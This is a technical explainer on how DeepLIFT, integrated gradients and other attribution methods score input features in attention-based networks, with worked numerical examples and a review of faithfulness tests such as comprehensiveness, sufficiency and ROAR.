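# How well DeepLIFT and other attribution methods explain attention-based neural networks

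## Attribution scores and attention layers

An attribution method scores how much each input feature, such as a word, an image patch or a laboratory result, contributed to one prediction of a trained model. People use these scores to debug models, look for bias and justify individual decisions. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) tested DeepLIFT, one of the better-known methods, on models of handwritten digits and DNA sequences. In the same year, a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Transformers rely on attention layers, which contain operations that DeepLIFT's rules were not designed for. Researchers still apply DeepLIFT to transformers, alongside a growing number of other attribution methods.

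Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, trained neural networks on 216,221 hospitalizations at two US medical centers. Twenty-four hours after a woman with metastatic breast cancer was admitted, the deep learning model put her risk of dying in hospital at 19.9%, while a conventional 28-factor score put it at 9.3%. She died ten days after admission. Her record held 175,639 data points, and a clinician who sees the 19.9% estimate will want to know which of them most affected it.

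The team answered with a timeline of the record that had some entries in red. These were notes on malignant pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs, caused by the cancer) and empyema (pus in the same space), antibiotics, a nursing entry on the risk of pressure ulcers, and the word "pleurx", the trade name of a small chest tube. The red marks came from attention-based networks that the team had trained separately on each type of data for the illustration, whereas the study's accuracy figures came from an ensemble of three kinds of network, only one of them attention-based. Rajkomar and colleagues called the case a proof of concept. A doctor would have picked much the same entries. That is reassuring, but it also calls for caution because people favor explanations that match their own expectations, even where another explanation is closer to what the network does, as Ancona, Öztireli and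 colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

The question is still open for newer models. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six attribution methods on models, including a transformer, that predict death and other outcomes in the records of 137,778 patients.

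### What an attribution score is

A model can be written as a function F of a list of input features x₁, …, xₙ. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers a₁, …, aₙ, where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x) relative to a reference input, a neutral input that represents the absence of the features. Ancona and colleagues omit the reference input from their definition but specify the output, because a network may have many outputs and a feature gets a separate score for each. An attribution score therefore belongs to one feature, one input and one output. For example, the word "pleurx" has one score for this patient's predicted death and would have a different one for her predicted length of stay.

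Neither definition specifies what "contribution" means, and the methods differ on it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method makes assumptions, because each must define a feature's absence or choose what quantity to divide up. They also distinguish attribution from causal claims about the world. A high score for an antibiotic order is not evidence that the antibiotic endangered the patient.

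### The gradient and gradient-times-input

The simplest candidate for a score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates it with a linear model, in which the score of a class is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, produces them all. The paper then takes their absolute values and, for color images, keeps the largest value across the color channels.

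Rate of change and contribution are different things, though, even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues give the example of capital after ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so anyone with a spare dollar should put it into the second investment. Now suppose that the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. The order has flipped. These last two numbers are the scores under gradient-times-input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value:

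aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

For a linear model without a constant term the scores add up to the output exactly. For anything else, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, explains, they are a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature went to zero. That makes zero the silent reference input of the method, whether or not zero is a neutral value for the feature in question. (A blood pressure of zero is not.)

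Both scores have the well-known flaw that they can be 0 for a feature that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one feature and one ReLU, a common unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network computes f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the feature has changed the output from 0 to 1, since the network has no other input. But the output is flat there, so the gradient is 0, and the gradient times the input is also 0.

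Shrikumar and colleagues give a two-feature version that is closer to the hospital case. The output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and both features equal 1. The features could represent two notes in the record that report the same effusion, either of which is enough to push the predicted risk to its maximum. Both gradients are 0. Deleting one note and rerunning the model doesn't help either, because the other note keeps the output at 1. The output falls to 0 only when both notes are deleted.

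Gradient-times-input can also overstate an input's contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single unit that outputs ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the score of x is 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the gradient has jumped to 1, so the score of x is 10.01. The method assigns −10 to the constant inside the unit, which makes the scores add up to the output but leaves the score of x far too large.

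A ReLU is enough to cause these failures, and they are the reason DeepLIFT and related methods compare the input with a reference input instead of relying on the slope at one point. Attention adds different difficulties, which come from the way a transformer works internally.

### Inside a transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which was designed for translation. It works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and could be single entries in a patient's record, such as a drug name or a lab value. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. It then keeps one vector per position, which each block updates in turn.

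An attribution method therefore gets a vector of gradients for each token, with one entry for each component of the embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two usual ways to reduce this vector to one number. One takes the length of the gradient vector. The other multiplies the gradient and embedding component by component and adds up the products, which is gradient-times-input for tokens. The results can differ considerably. For an embedding (1, −2) and a gradient (0.5, 0.5), the length is 0.71 and the sum of products is −0.5. Because a length is never negative, the first method cannot distinguish a token that raised the output from one that lowered it.

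Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, the model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the query at i and forms the dot product with the key at every position j that i may draw on. (In models that generate text, these are only i itself and the positions before it.) The result is the attention score for the pair. Vaswani and colleagues divide it by the square root of the length of the key vectors, because they suspected that large products would push the next step into a region where gradients are extremely small. That next step is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

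wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the attention score and wᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The weights for position i are positive and sum to 1. The output for position i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. An attention head is a set of query, key and value matrices together with this computation. A block runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original model) and combines their outputs.

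The terms "attention score" and "attention weight" are easy to confuse, and a good part of the literature uses them loosely. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them. The distinction matters because a change in a score and a change in a weight can have very different effects on the output. Neither is an attribution score, which relates a feature of the input to the final output of the whole model.

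The block adds the output of attention to the old vector, which is called a residual connection. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately, using two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function such as ReLU between them. A second residual connection adds the result to the feed-forward part's input.

Layer normalization comes after each part in the original design and before each part in most recent models. It subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Some models, such as Llama 2, skip the mean subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead.

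After the last block, one more matrix turns the final vector into logits, which are unnormalized scores for the possible outputs. A language model has one logit for each token in its vocabulary, while a mortality model may have just one, for death. A last softmax or similar function converts logits into probabilities. Attribution methods can start from either, and the choice matters somewhat. When Simonyan and colleagues generated images to typify a class, they used the unnormalized score, since the probability of a class can rise only because the scores of other classes fall.

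### One attention head in numbers

Suppose an attention head's queries, keys and values are single numbers, so dividing by the square root of the key dimension, which is 1, changes nothing. The record has two tokens, "effusion" and "ambulatory", and the query at the position used for the prediction is 2.

| Token | Key | Attention score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
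| effusion | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| ambulatory | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | −1 | −0.12 |

The attention weights are e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88 and e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 1 / 8.39 ≈ 0.12. The head's output is therefore about 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. If a higher output means a higher risk of death, "effusion" raised the predicted risk and "ambulatory" lowered it slightly.

The model computed the weights 0.88 and 0.12 from the same record that supplied the values, so they are not constants. If they were, this would be an ordinary weighted sum, and we could read the contributions off the last column.

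### Three operations that a plain network lacks

A plain feed-forward network multiplies its inputs by weights fixed during training, adds up the products and applies a function of one variable to each sum. DeepLIFT has a rule for each step. A transformer block differs from this pattern in three ways, and Edin and colleagues trace problems with gradient-based methods to all three.

Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and both factors in each product depend on the input. In the example, doubling both the query and the key of "effusion" quadruples the attention score from 2 to 8, whereas doubling the input to a layer with a fixed weight would only double its output. One token can supply both the query and the key, because the model derives them from the same sequence. Some recurrent networks also multiply signals together in their gates, and Ancona and colleagues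 found that DeepLIFT broke down on these networks.

The softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, so raising one position's score lowers the weights of the others. If the key of "ambulatory" rises from 0 to 1, both tokens have an attention score of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and the head's output falls from 0.76 to 0. The weight of "effusion" drops from 0.88 to 0.5 although nothing about that token has changed.

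Normalization rescales all the components of a vector together. For example, root-mean-square normalization divides the vector (3, 4) by its root mean square, about 3.54, to give (0.85, 1.13). If the first component is set to zero, the divisor falls to 2.83 and the second output rises from 1.13 to 1.41, even though the second input is still 4.

### The families of methods

Researchers have tried several kinds of attribution method on models with these operations. The gradient and gradient-times-input use ordinary backpropagation and treat the transformer like any other differentiable function. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients compare the input with a reference input and divide the difference in output among the features. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output value back through the network using a rule for each kind of layer, and its variants for transformers differ mainly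 in how they handle the softmax. Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), from Edin and colleagues, modifies backpropagation at the softmax, normalization and products. Attention-based methods start from the attention weights, either alone or, as Chefer and colleagues do, multiplied by their gradients and combined across layers. Perturbation methods, such as LIME and SHAP, remove or replace features and run the model again, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals but can take hours for a single image.

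## Faithfulness tests and comparison with a random ranking

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order of features, and 0 means no relation). The methods disagree partly because they measure different kinds of contribution. But some rankings may be wrong about the model, and users need a way to identify them.

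### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually uses, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Because the highlights look sensible only next to right answers, users make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with which words the model used.

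Conversely, if a mortality model relied on the intensive care unit's letterhead, a faithful explanation would highlight it, and doctors would find the explanation absurd.

Real data show a similar gap. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. On reports of clinical trials, the attention weights of a recurrent network agreed with the marked passages far better than random scores did (0.51 against 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1). But removing the words with the highest weights changed the prediction no more than removing random words did. The network was poor at the task, so this is an extreme case.

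Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human ratings or human-marked evidence, since both measure plausibility. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for example when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. They think a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never exist, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. Researchers can instead measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

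### Tests that remove features

Most faithfulness tests change the input. If the model uses a feature, removing it should change the output. Researchers delete the feature or replace it with a mask token, a zero or an average value, then run the model again.

Let F(x) be the model's probability for the class that it predicted. The leave-one-out score of feature i is

Lᵢ = F(x) − F(x without feature i)

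One test is to check how well a method's attribution scores correlate with these values. DeYoung and colleagues instead remove features as a group. If T is the set of the k features with the highest attribution scores, then

comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without T)

sufficiency = F(x) − F(T alone)

A good set T has high comprehensiveness, which shows that the prediction depended on its features, and low sufficiency, which shows that those features alone nearly restore the prediction. Either score is negative when removing part of the input makes the model more confident. Both scores depend on k, so DeYoung and colleagues average them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

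Another option is to remove the features one after another and plot the model's output as a curve. With a good ranking, the curve falls quickly when the most relevant features are removed first and stays high for a long time when the least relevant are removed first. Comprehensiveness is the drop on the first curve after k removals, and sufficiency is the drop on the second curve when only k features remain.

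Suppose a model reads the review "It was dull and tedious" and gives a probability of 0.95 that it is negative. (All the outputs in this example are invented.) Removing one word at a time gives the leave-one-out scores:

| Word removed | Output | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| it | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| was | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| dull | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| and | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| tedious | 0.91 | 0.04 |

No single word matters much. If both adjectives go, however, the output drops to 0.50, which is what the model outputs when it has no evidence. A good ranking therefore puts the adjectives at the top: tedious, dull, was, and, it. A random draw might give: and, tedious, it, was, dull. The two rankings produce these curves:

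| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking, most relevant first | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random ranking, most relevant first | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Good ranking, least relevant first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Random ranking, least relevant first | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For k = 2, the good ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, and the random one has 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04. Their sufficiency scores are close, at 0.07 and 0.09, because one adjective is enough to keep the prediction negative and the random ranking happened to put "tedious" second.

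Suppose a second method's scores match the leave-one-out scores exactly, so it ranks the words in the order "was", "tedious", "dull", "and", "it". Its rank correlation with leave-one-out is 1, while that of the good ranking is only 0.7. But the good ranking does better on comprehensiveness. Removing "was" and "tedious" leaves "dull" in place, so the output drops by only 0.11, to 0.84, compared with a drop of 0.45 for the good ranking. Leave-one-out measures what a word adds while all the others are present, whereas comprehensiveness measures what a group of words adds together. When features duplicate each other, like two notes about the same effusion, the two tests can easily favor different methods.

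Tests of this kind assume that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg list but do not endorse. It fails for "dull" and "tedious", whose contributions depend on each other.

### What a random ranking controls for

Removing any of the ten possible pairs of the five words lowers the output. The drop is 0.45 for the two adjectives and between 0.01 and 0.11 for the other nine pairs, and the average over all ten is 0.09. The second method's drop of 0.11 is therefore about what a random ranking would give on average, although a reader who saw only that drop might think the method had found important words.

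Larger deletions reduce accuracy far more. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with an average color, and a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. The same drop after replacing 90% of the pixels chosen by an attribution method would therefore not show that the method is better than random selection.

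A random ranking removes the same number of features in the same way, but without any knowledge of the model. Only the difference between the method's drop and the random drop can count in the method's favor. That makes the random ranking a minimum that any method should beat. (There is even a theorem that certain methods cannot beat chance on some questions about a model.)

One random draw is not enough for a comparison. In the example, one draw in ten ranks the two adjectives highest and ties with the good ranking. DeYoung and colleagues average their random results over ten runs. The spread of the draws also matters, because it shows how far above the average a random ranking can score by luck.

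The comparison should also be paired. The method and the random ranking should remove the same number of features from the same inputs, and the analysis should use the difference between their results on each input. Predictions vary widely in how many words can be removed before they change, and in an unpaired comparison this variation can hide a real difference between two rankings.

Counting how often a method beats a random ranking can mislead. If a method beats the random ranking by 0.001 on 90 patient records and loses by 0.2 on ten, it wins 90% of the time, but its average comprehensiveness is about 0.02 lower. Wins are also weak evidence when there are few comparisons, because a method no better than chance would win at least six of nine independent comparisons about a quarter of the time. Fan and colleagues count wins against a random ranking on a single combined score, and do not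 describe repeated random draws or their spread.

Combining comprehensiveness and sufficiency is risky because they can give conflicting results for random rankings. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports both for mortality models. For one model, removing a random 10 to 50% of the features changed the prediction by at most 0.005, compared with 0.045 to 0.132 for features chosen by attention. But on sufficiency, the random ranking did better than both attention and integrated gradients at every fraction. When only 10% of the features were kept, the loss was 0.056 for random features, 0.091 for attention and 0.164 for integrated gradients. This may be because many entries in a record carry similar information, so a random tenth of them contains some of each kind.

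### Retraining tests and what followed

DeYoung and colleagues borrowed the idea of removing features in order of relevance from Samek and colleagues, who applied it to image classifiers in a 2016 paper. Hooker and colleagues objected that the classifier in such a test was not trained on images with missing pixels, so a drop in accuracy may be due to the loss of information or just to the strange appearance of the image.

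Their alternative, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), removes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, then trains a new network from scratch. They repeated the training five times for each method and each fraction of pixels removed. A network retrained with a random 90% of the pixels removed still reached 63.53% accuracy, so most of the earlier collapse had come from unfamiliar inputs.

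On three image datasets, and at every fraction of pixels removed, removing the pixels ranked highest by two standard methods, gradients and integrated gradients, lowered a retrained network's accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Two variants did far better than random. One averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the other takes the variance of the gradients over those copies.

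Retraining has two drawbacks besides the computing time. The network being tested is no longer the one that the method explained, and it can learn to use remaining pixels that hold the same information as the removed ones, even if the original network didn't use them. ROAR therefore measures how much information the removed pixels held about the label, which is related to faithfulness but not the same.

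Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that applying a Gaussian blur to an attribution map improved its ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The blur cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the map. But it makes ROAR remove connected patches, which take away more of an object than scattered pixels do. When 90% of each bird photograph was removed without using the model to choose the pixels, a retrained network reached 62% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered at random and 5% if they formed one random rectangle. A fair random control therefore has to match the shape of what the method removes, and the same presumably applies to methods that select whole phrases in a text.

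In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) masked from 0 to 100% of the words in steps of 10%, in order of relevance, and calculated the area under each resulting curve. They tested nine variants of attribution methods on three tasks and three kinds of network, including the transformer BERT, and included random scores for comparison. On movie reviews with BERT, four of the nine had a lower overall score than random. The overall score averages several properties, including agreement with human annotators, so it doesn't measure faithfulness alone. Gradient-times-input scored above random (0.68 against 0.52) when they reduced each word's vector to its length, but below random (0.43) when they averaged its components.

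Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) used a tougher control, random search, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Random search draws many random sets of words, runs the model on each and keeps the set with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency. In the five-word example, ten random pairs would include the two adjectives about 65% of the time. They gave every method the same amount of computation on six text datasets. Of the methods tested, which included LIME and integrated gradients, only their own local search consistently beat random search. Random search has an advantage because it directly optimizes the score that the test reports, but this also shows that a high comprehensiveness score doesn't require an attribution method.

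Similar scores don't imply similar explanations either. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on networks that plan vehicle routes. The three methods highlighted different kinds of features, but perturbing the location each method ranked highest changed nearly the same share of decisions, with an average difference of at most two percentage points. The study also includes a control that randomizes the model instead of the ranking. For one type of network, perturbing the top location changed 47% of decisions with trained weights and 27% with random weights, so more than half of the apparent success also appeared without any training.

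### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to removal tests is that a text with blanks in it is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output on that text may mean little. This objection led Hooker and colleagues to retrain their models. "Was" had the highest leave-one-out score in the example above, perhaps only because "It dull and tedious" is not a sentence.

Hase and colleagues accept the conclusion but give a different reason. They argue that for one particular trained model, replacing the features is clearly what caused a drop in the output, but training never taught the model what to do with the replacement. For example, someone might train BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, and then explain a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation compares the prediction with the model's output for a lone mask token, which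 never appeared in the training data. That output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. People expect an explanation to tell them what the model learned from data, but this one partly reflects those weights and settings.

The choice of replacement can determine which method ranks first. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that the order depended on what replaced the removed pixels. They also proved that this happens in linear models. The two investments from the previous section show why. If "removing" an investment means setting it to zero, the first matters more ($105,000 against $10,000), and gradient-times-input ranks them correctly. If it means adding a small random amount, the second matters more, because each extra dollar there yields $10 instead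 of $1.05, and the plain gradient ranks them correctly.

Picard and colleagues also examined the insertion test, which starts from an empty image and adds the most relevant pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but 80% of the score came from steps where the image was still far from natural. None of the existing pixel replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the image natural. Other researchers call this problem missingness bias, and work on it continues, for instance in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026).

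Comparing a method with a random ranking partly addresses the objection that removing words creates unnatural inputs. Removing random words does too, so the damage common to both rankings cancels out. But if a method tends to pick words like "was", whose removal disrupts the model's processing more than the removal of an average word, the extra damage doesn't cancel.

Hase and colleagues propose making masked inputs familiar to the model by adding a copy of each training example that keeps only a random 5 to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, and the resulting models were much more robust to missing words. Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the same model that is being explained. But the model has to be trained this way from the start, so the approach doesn't help with a model that is already in use.

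Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, leave the model unchanged and make the replacements fluent. They train a second language model as an editor. Given a text with the top-ranked 10% of its words blanked out, the editor fills the blanks to fit a different label. If the first model's prediction doesn't flip, they raise the share of blanks in steps of 10%, up to 50%. They judge an attribution method more faithful if it needs fewer blanks to flip the prediction.

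To check whether the edited texts were natural, they counted how many were more surprising to the model than 99% of the original sentences. For a general instruction-following version of Gemma-2b, a small Google model, about 95% of the texts with mask tokens and 20% of those with deleted words passed this threshold when gradients were used to choose the words. With the three editors, 1 to 8% did. For a version of Gemma that they had fine-tuned on the task, almost none of the texts passed it, whatever the replacement. The objection may therefore matter less for a specialized classifier than for a general language model.

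The rankings of methods also agreed well across editors, and some methods still did no better than a random ranking. The weak point is the editor, which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge may flip the prediction through a shortcut that the model is sensitive to.

Another reply is to build a task in which the informative features are known. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only the first four contained a small contribution from the quantity that determined the label. All 16 also contained much larger shared noise. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which placed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these features were removed, so the test wrongly scored the ranking as good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were removed.

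The test without retraining may have correctly shown which features the model uses, even though the result seems to clearly favor retraining. The 12 features contain no information about the label on their own, but a linear model can use them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The model may well rely on them for this, so knowing which features are informative on their own isn't enough to determine which ones it uses.

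Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, went further and used data with nothing to learn. They fine-tuned BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of periods and commas, with random labels. The models performed at chance. Over many sequences, the top-scored token should then fall equally often on every position, and on each kind of token in proportion to how often it appears. Any consistent departure is a bias for certain positions or tokens.

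The study tested six attribution methods on ten training runs per model and measured position bias as the distance from an even distribution, from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the maximum). On the periods and commas, the plain gradient had a bias of 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, where it strongly favored the first token. Integrated gradients had a bias of 0.11 with BERT and 0.16 with ModernBERT, but with ModernBERT it somewhat preferred periods to commas. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the difference in bias. On sequences of distinct punctuation marks, both were between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method, because the output of a model that has learned nothing hardly changes when any tokens are removed.

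Some of this bias may come from the models. A network trained on random labels could still respond more strongly to its first token, and a faithful method would then show that. But the methods gave different results on the same trained models, so at least some of them must add a bias of their own. In real text, the important words may often come first, for example if reports usually open with the diagnosis. A method that favors the first position would then beat a random ranking even if its scores did not reflect the model at all. Hooker and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in images by adding an edge detector, which uses the image but not the model. For text, a ranking that simply takes the words in order could serve as the same kind of baseline.

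## DeepLIFT and integrated gradients: scores from comparison with a reference input

When Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients, they considered removal tests and gave up on them. No test they could think of told them whether a bad result came from the altered input, the model or the attribution method. So they wrote down properties that attribution scores should have and looked for a method with those properties. One property is completeness: the scores add up to the output for the real input minus the output for the reference input. With x⁰ for the reference input,

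a₁ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x⁰)

DeepLIFT starts from the same requirement, called summation-to-delta. Gradient-times-input violates it in the example of the two effusion notes, where the output rises by 1 but each note gets a score of 0.

Completeness doesn't determine the individual scores, though. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) points out that one number can be split into n parts in infinitely many ways. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are two ways of choosing a split.

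### DeepLIFT step by step

DeepLIFT runs the network on the reference input and on the real input and records the value of every unit both times. The difference for a unit t is Δt = t − t⁰. The method then works backward from the output and asks, at each step, how much of a unit's difference comes from the difference in each of its inputs. If C is the contribution of x to Δt, the multiplier is

m(x→t) = C / Δx

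A multiplier resembles a gradient, but it describes the change between two points instead of the slope at one. Shrikumar and colleagues combine multipliers across layers with a chain rule that looks like the one for gradients:

m(x→z) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→z)

One backward pass therefore gives the multipliers for all input features, and multiplying each by its feature's Δx gives the attribution scores.

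DeepLIFT uses rules to find the multipliers for single steps. The Linear rule covers weighted sums, y = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. It gives xᵢ the multiplier wᵢ, and the constant b cancels because it is the same in both runs. The Rescale rule covers functions of one variable, such as ReLU. Since x is the only input, it must account for all of Δy, so the multiplier is Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

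For the two notes, the network computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the reference input is (0, 0) and the real input is (1, 1):

| Step | Value at (0, 0) | Value at (1, 1) | Difference | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 for each feature |
| r = ReLU(h) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 / −2 = 0.5 |
| y = 1 − r | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The multiplier from each feature to the output is (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5. Each feature changed by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to 1. The gradient of the ReLU at h = −1 is 0, so ordinary backpropagation gave each feature a score of 0.

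The Rescale rule also fixes the other flaw of gradient-times-input. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01, with a reference input of 0, the rule gives x a score of 0.01, which equals the output, while gradient-times-input gives it 10.01.

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit instead of the probability. Suppose the logit is x₁ + x₂ and both features are 0 in the reference input, where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, so x₁ gets a score of about 0.5 when explaining the probability. At (100, 100) the probability is still almost 1, and each feature gets only about 0.25, even though x₁ now adds twice as much to the logit. When there are several classes, Shrikumar and colleagues also subtract the average contribution across classes, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

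### Features that matter only together

Some outputs depend on two features occurring together. For example, a model might raise a patient's predicted risk only if the record shows two drugs that interact. The function min(x₁, x₂) behaves like this, and a network can compute it as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 3), the output is 1. Compared with the reference input (0, 0), the ReLU's input falls from 0 to −2 but its output stays at 0, so the Rescale multiplier is 0. Rescale therefore gives all the credit to x₁ and none to x₂, although the output would fall to 0 if x₂ were 0.

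Shrikumar and colleagues wrote a third rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. It separates the positive part of a unit's input difference, Δx⁺, from the negative part, Δx⁻. It then averages the effect of each part alone and its effect once the other part is in place. For the positive part,

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

and the formula for Δy⁻ swaps the two signs. In the example, x₁ pushes the ReLU's input up by 1 and x₂ pushes it down by 3. The push of +1 raises the ReLU's output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so Δy⁺ is 0.5. The push of −3 has no effect if it comes first and lowers the output by 1 if it comes second, so Δy⁻ is −0.5. The network subtracts the ReLU from x₁, which leaves x₁ with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x₂ with 0.5.

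These are the Shapley values of the two parts. A Shapley value, a term from game theory, is a participant's effect averaged over every order in which the participants could join.

Shrikumar and colleagues call the all-or-nothing answer misleading. Integrated gradients gives the same answer, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this function at (1, 3), find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either that answer or the even split. Which is better depends on what the user wants to know. x₁ limits the output, and a small change in x₂ would not change it. But deleting either feature brings the output to 0, so anyone who plans to judge the scores by deletion should expect the two features to rank equally.

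The choice of rule affected the results in the 2017 experiments. One test on handwritten digits involved erasing up to 157 pixels to make, for example, an 8 look like a 3 or a 6 to the network. RevealCancel identified better pixels to erase than the other backpropagation methods, and using Rescale instead gave worse results. In a test on simulated DNA, one output required two short patterns to be present together. Rescale, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input sometimes missed one of the patterns, and RevealCancel corrected this. But using RevealCancel on every layer also added noise to the scores. The cleanest scores came from using Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the fully connected one. Even before transformers, "DeepLIFT" could therefore mean at least three procedures, using Rescale, RevealCancel or a combination of the two.

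### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs no rules for particular layers. It moves the input in a straight line from the reference input to the real one and averages the gradient along the way:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example of the two notes, both features equal α at a given point on the path, where the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α). The gradient for each feature is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second half, so it averages 0.5. Each feature changed by 1, so each again gets a score of 0.5.

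Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the changes along the path must add up to the total change. Software approximates the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 runs of the network. Fan and colleagues use 50 steps in their clinical benchmark. DeepLIFT's main practical advantage is that it needs one backward pass.

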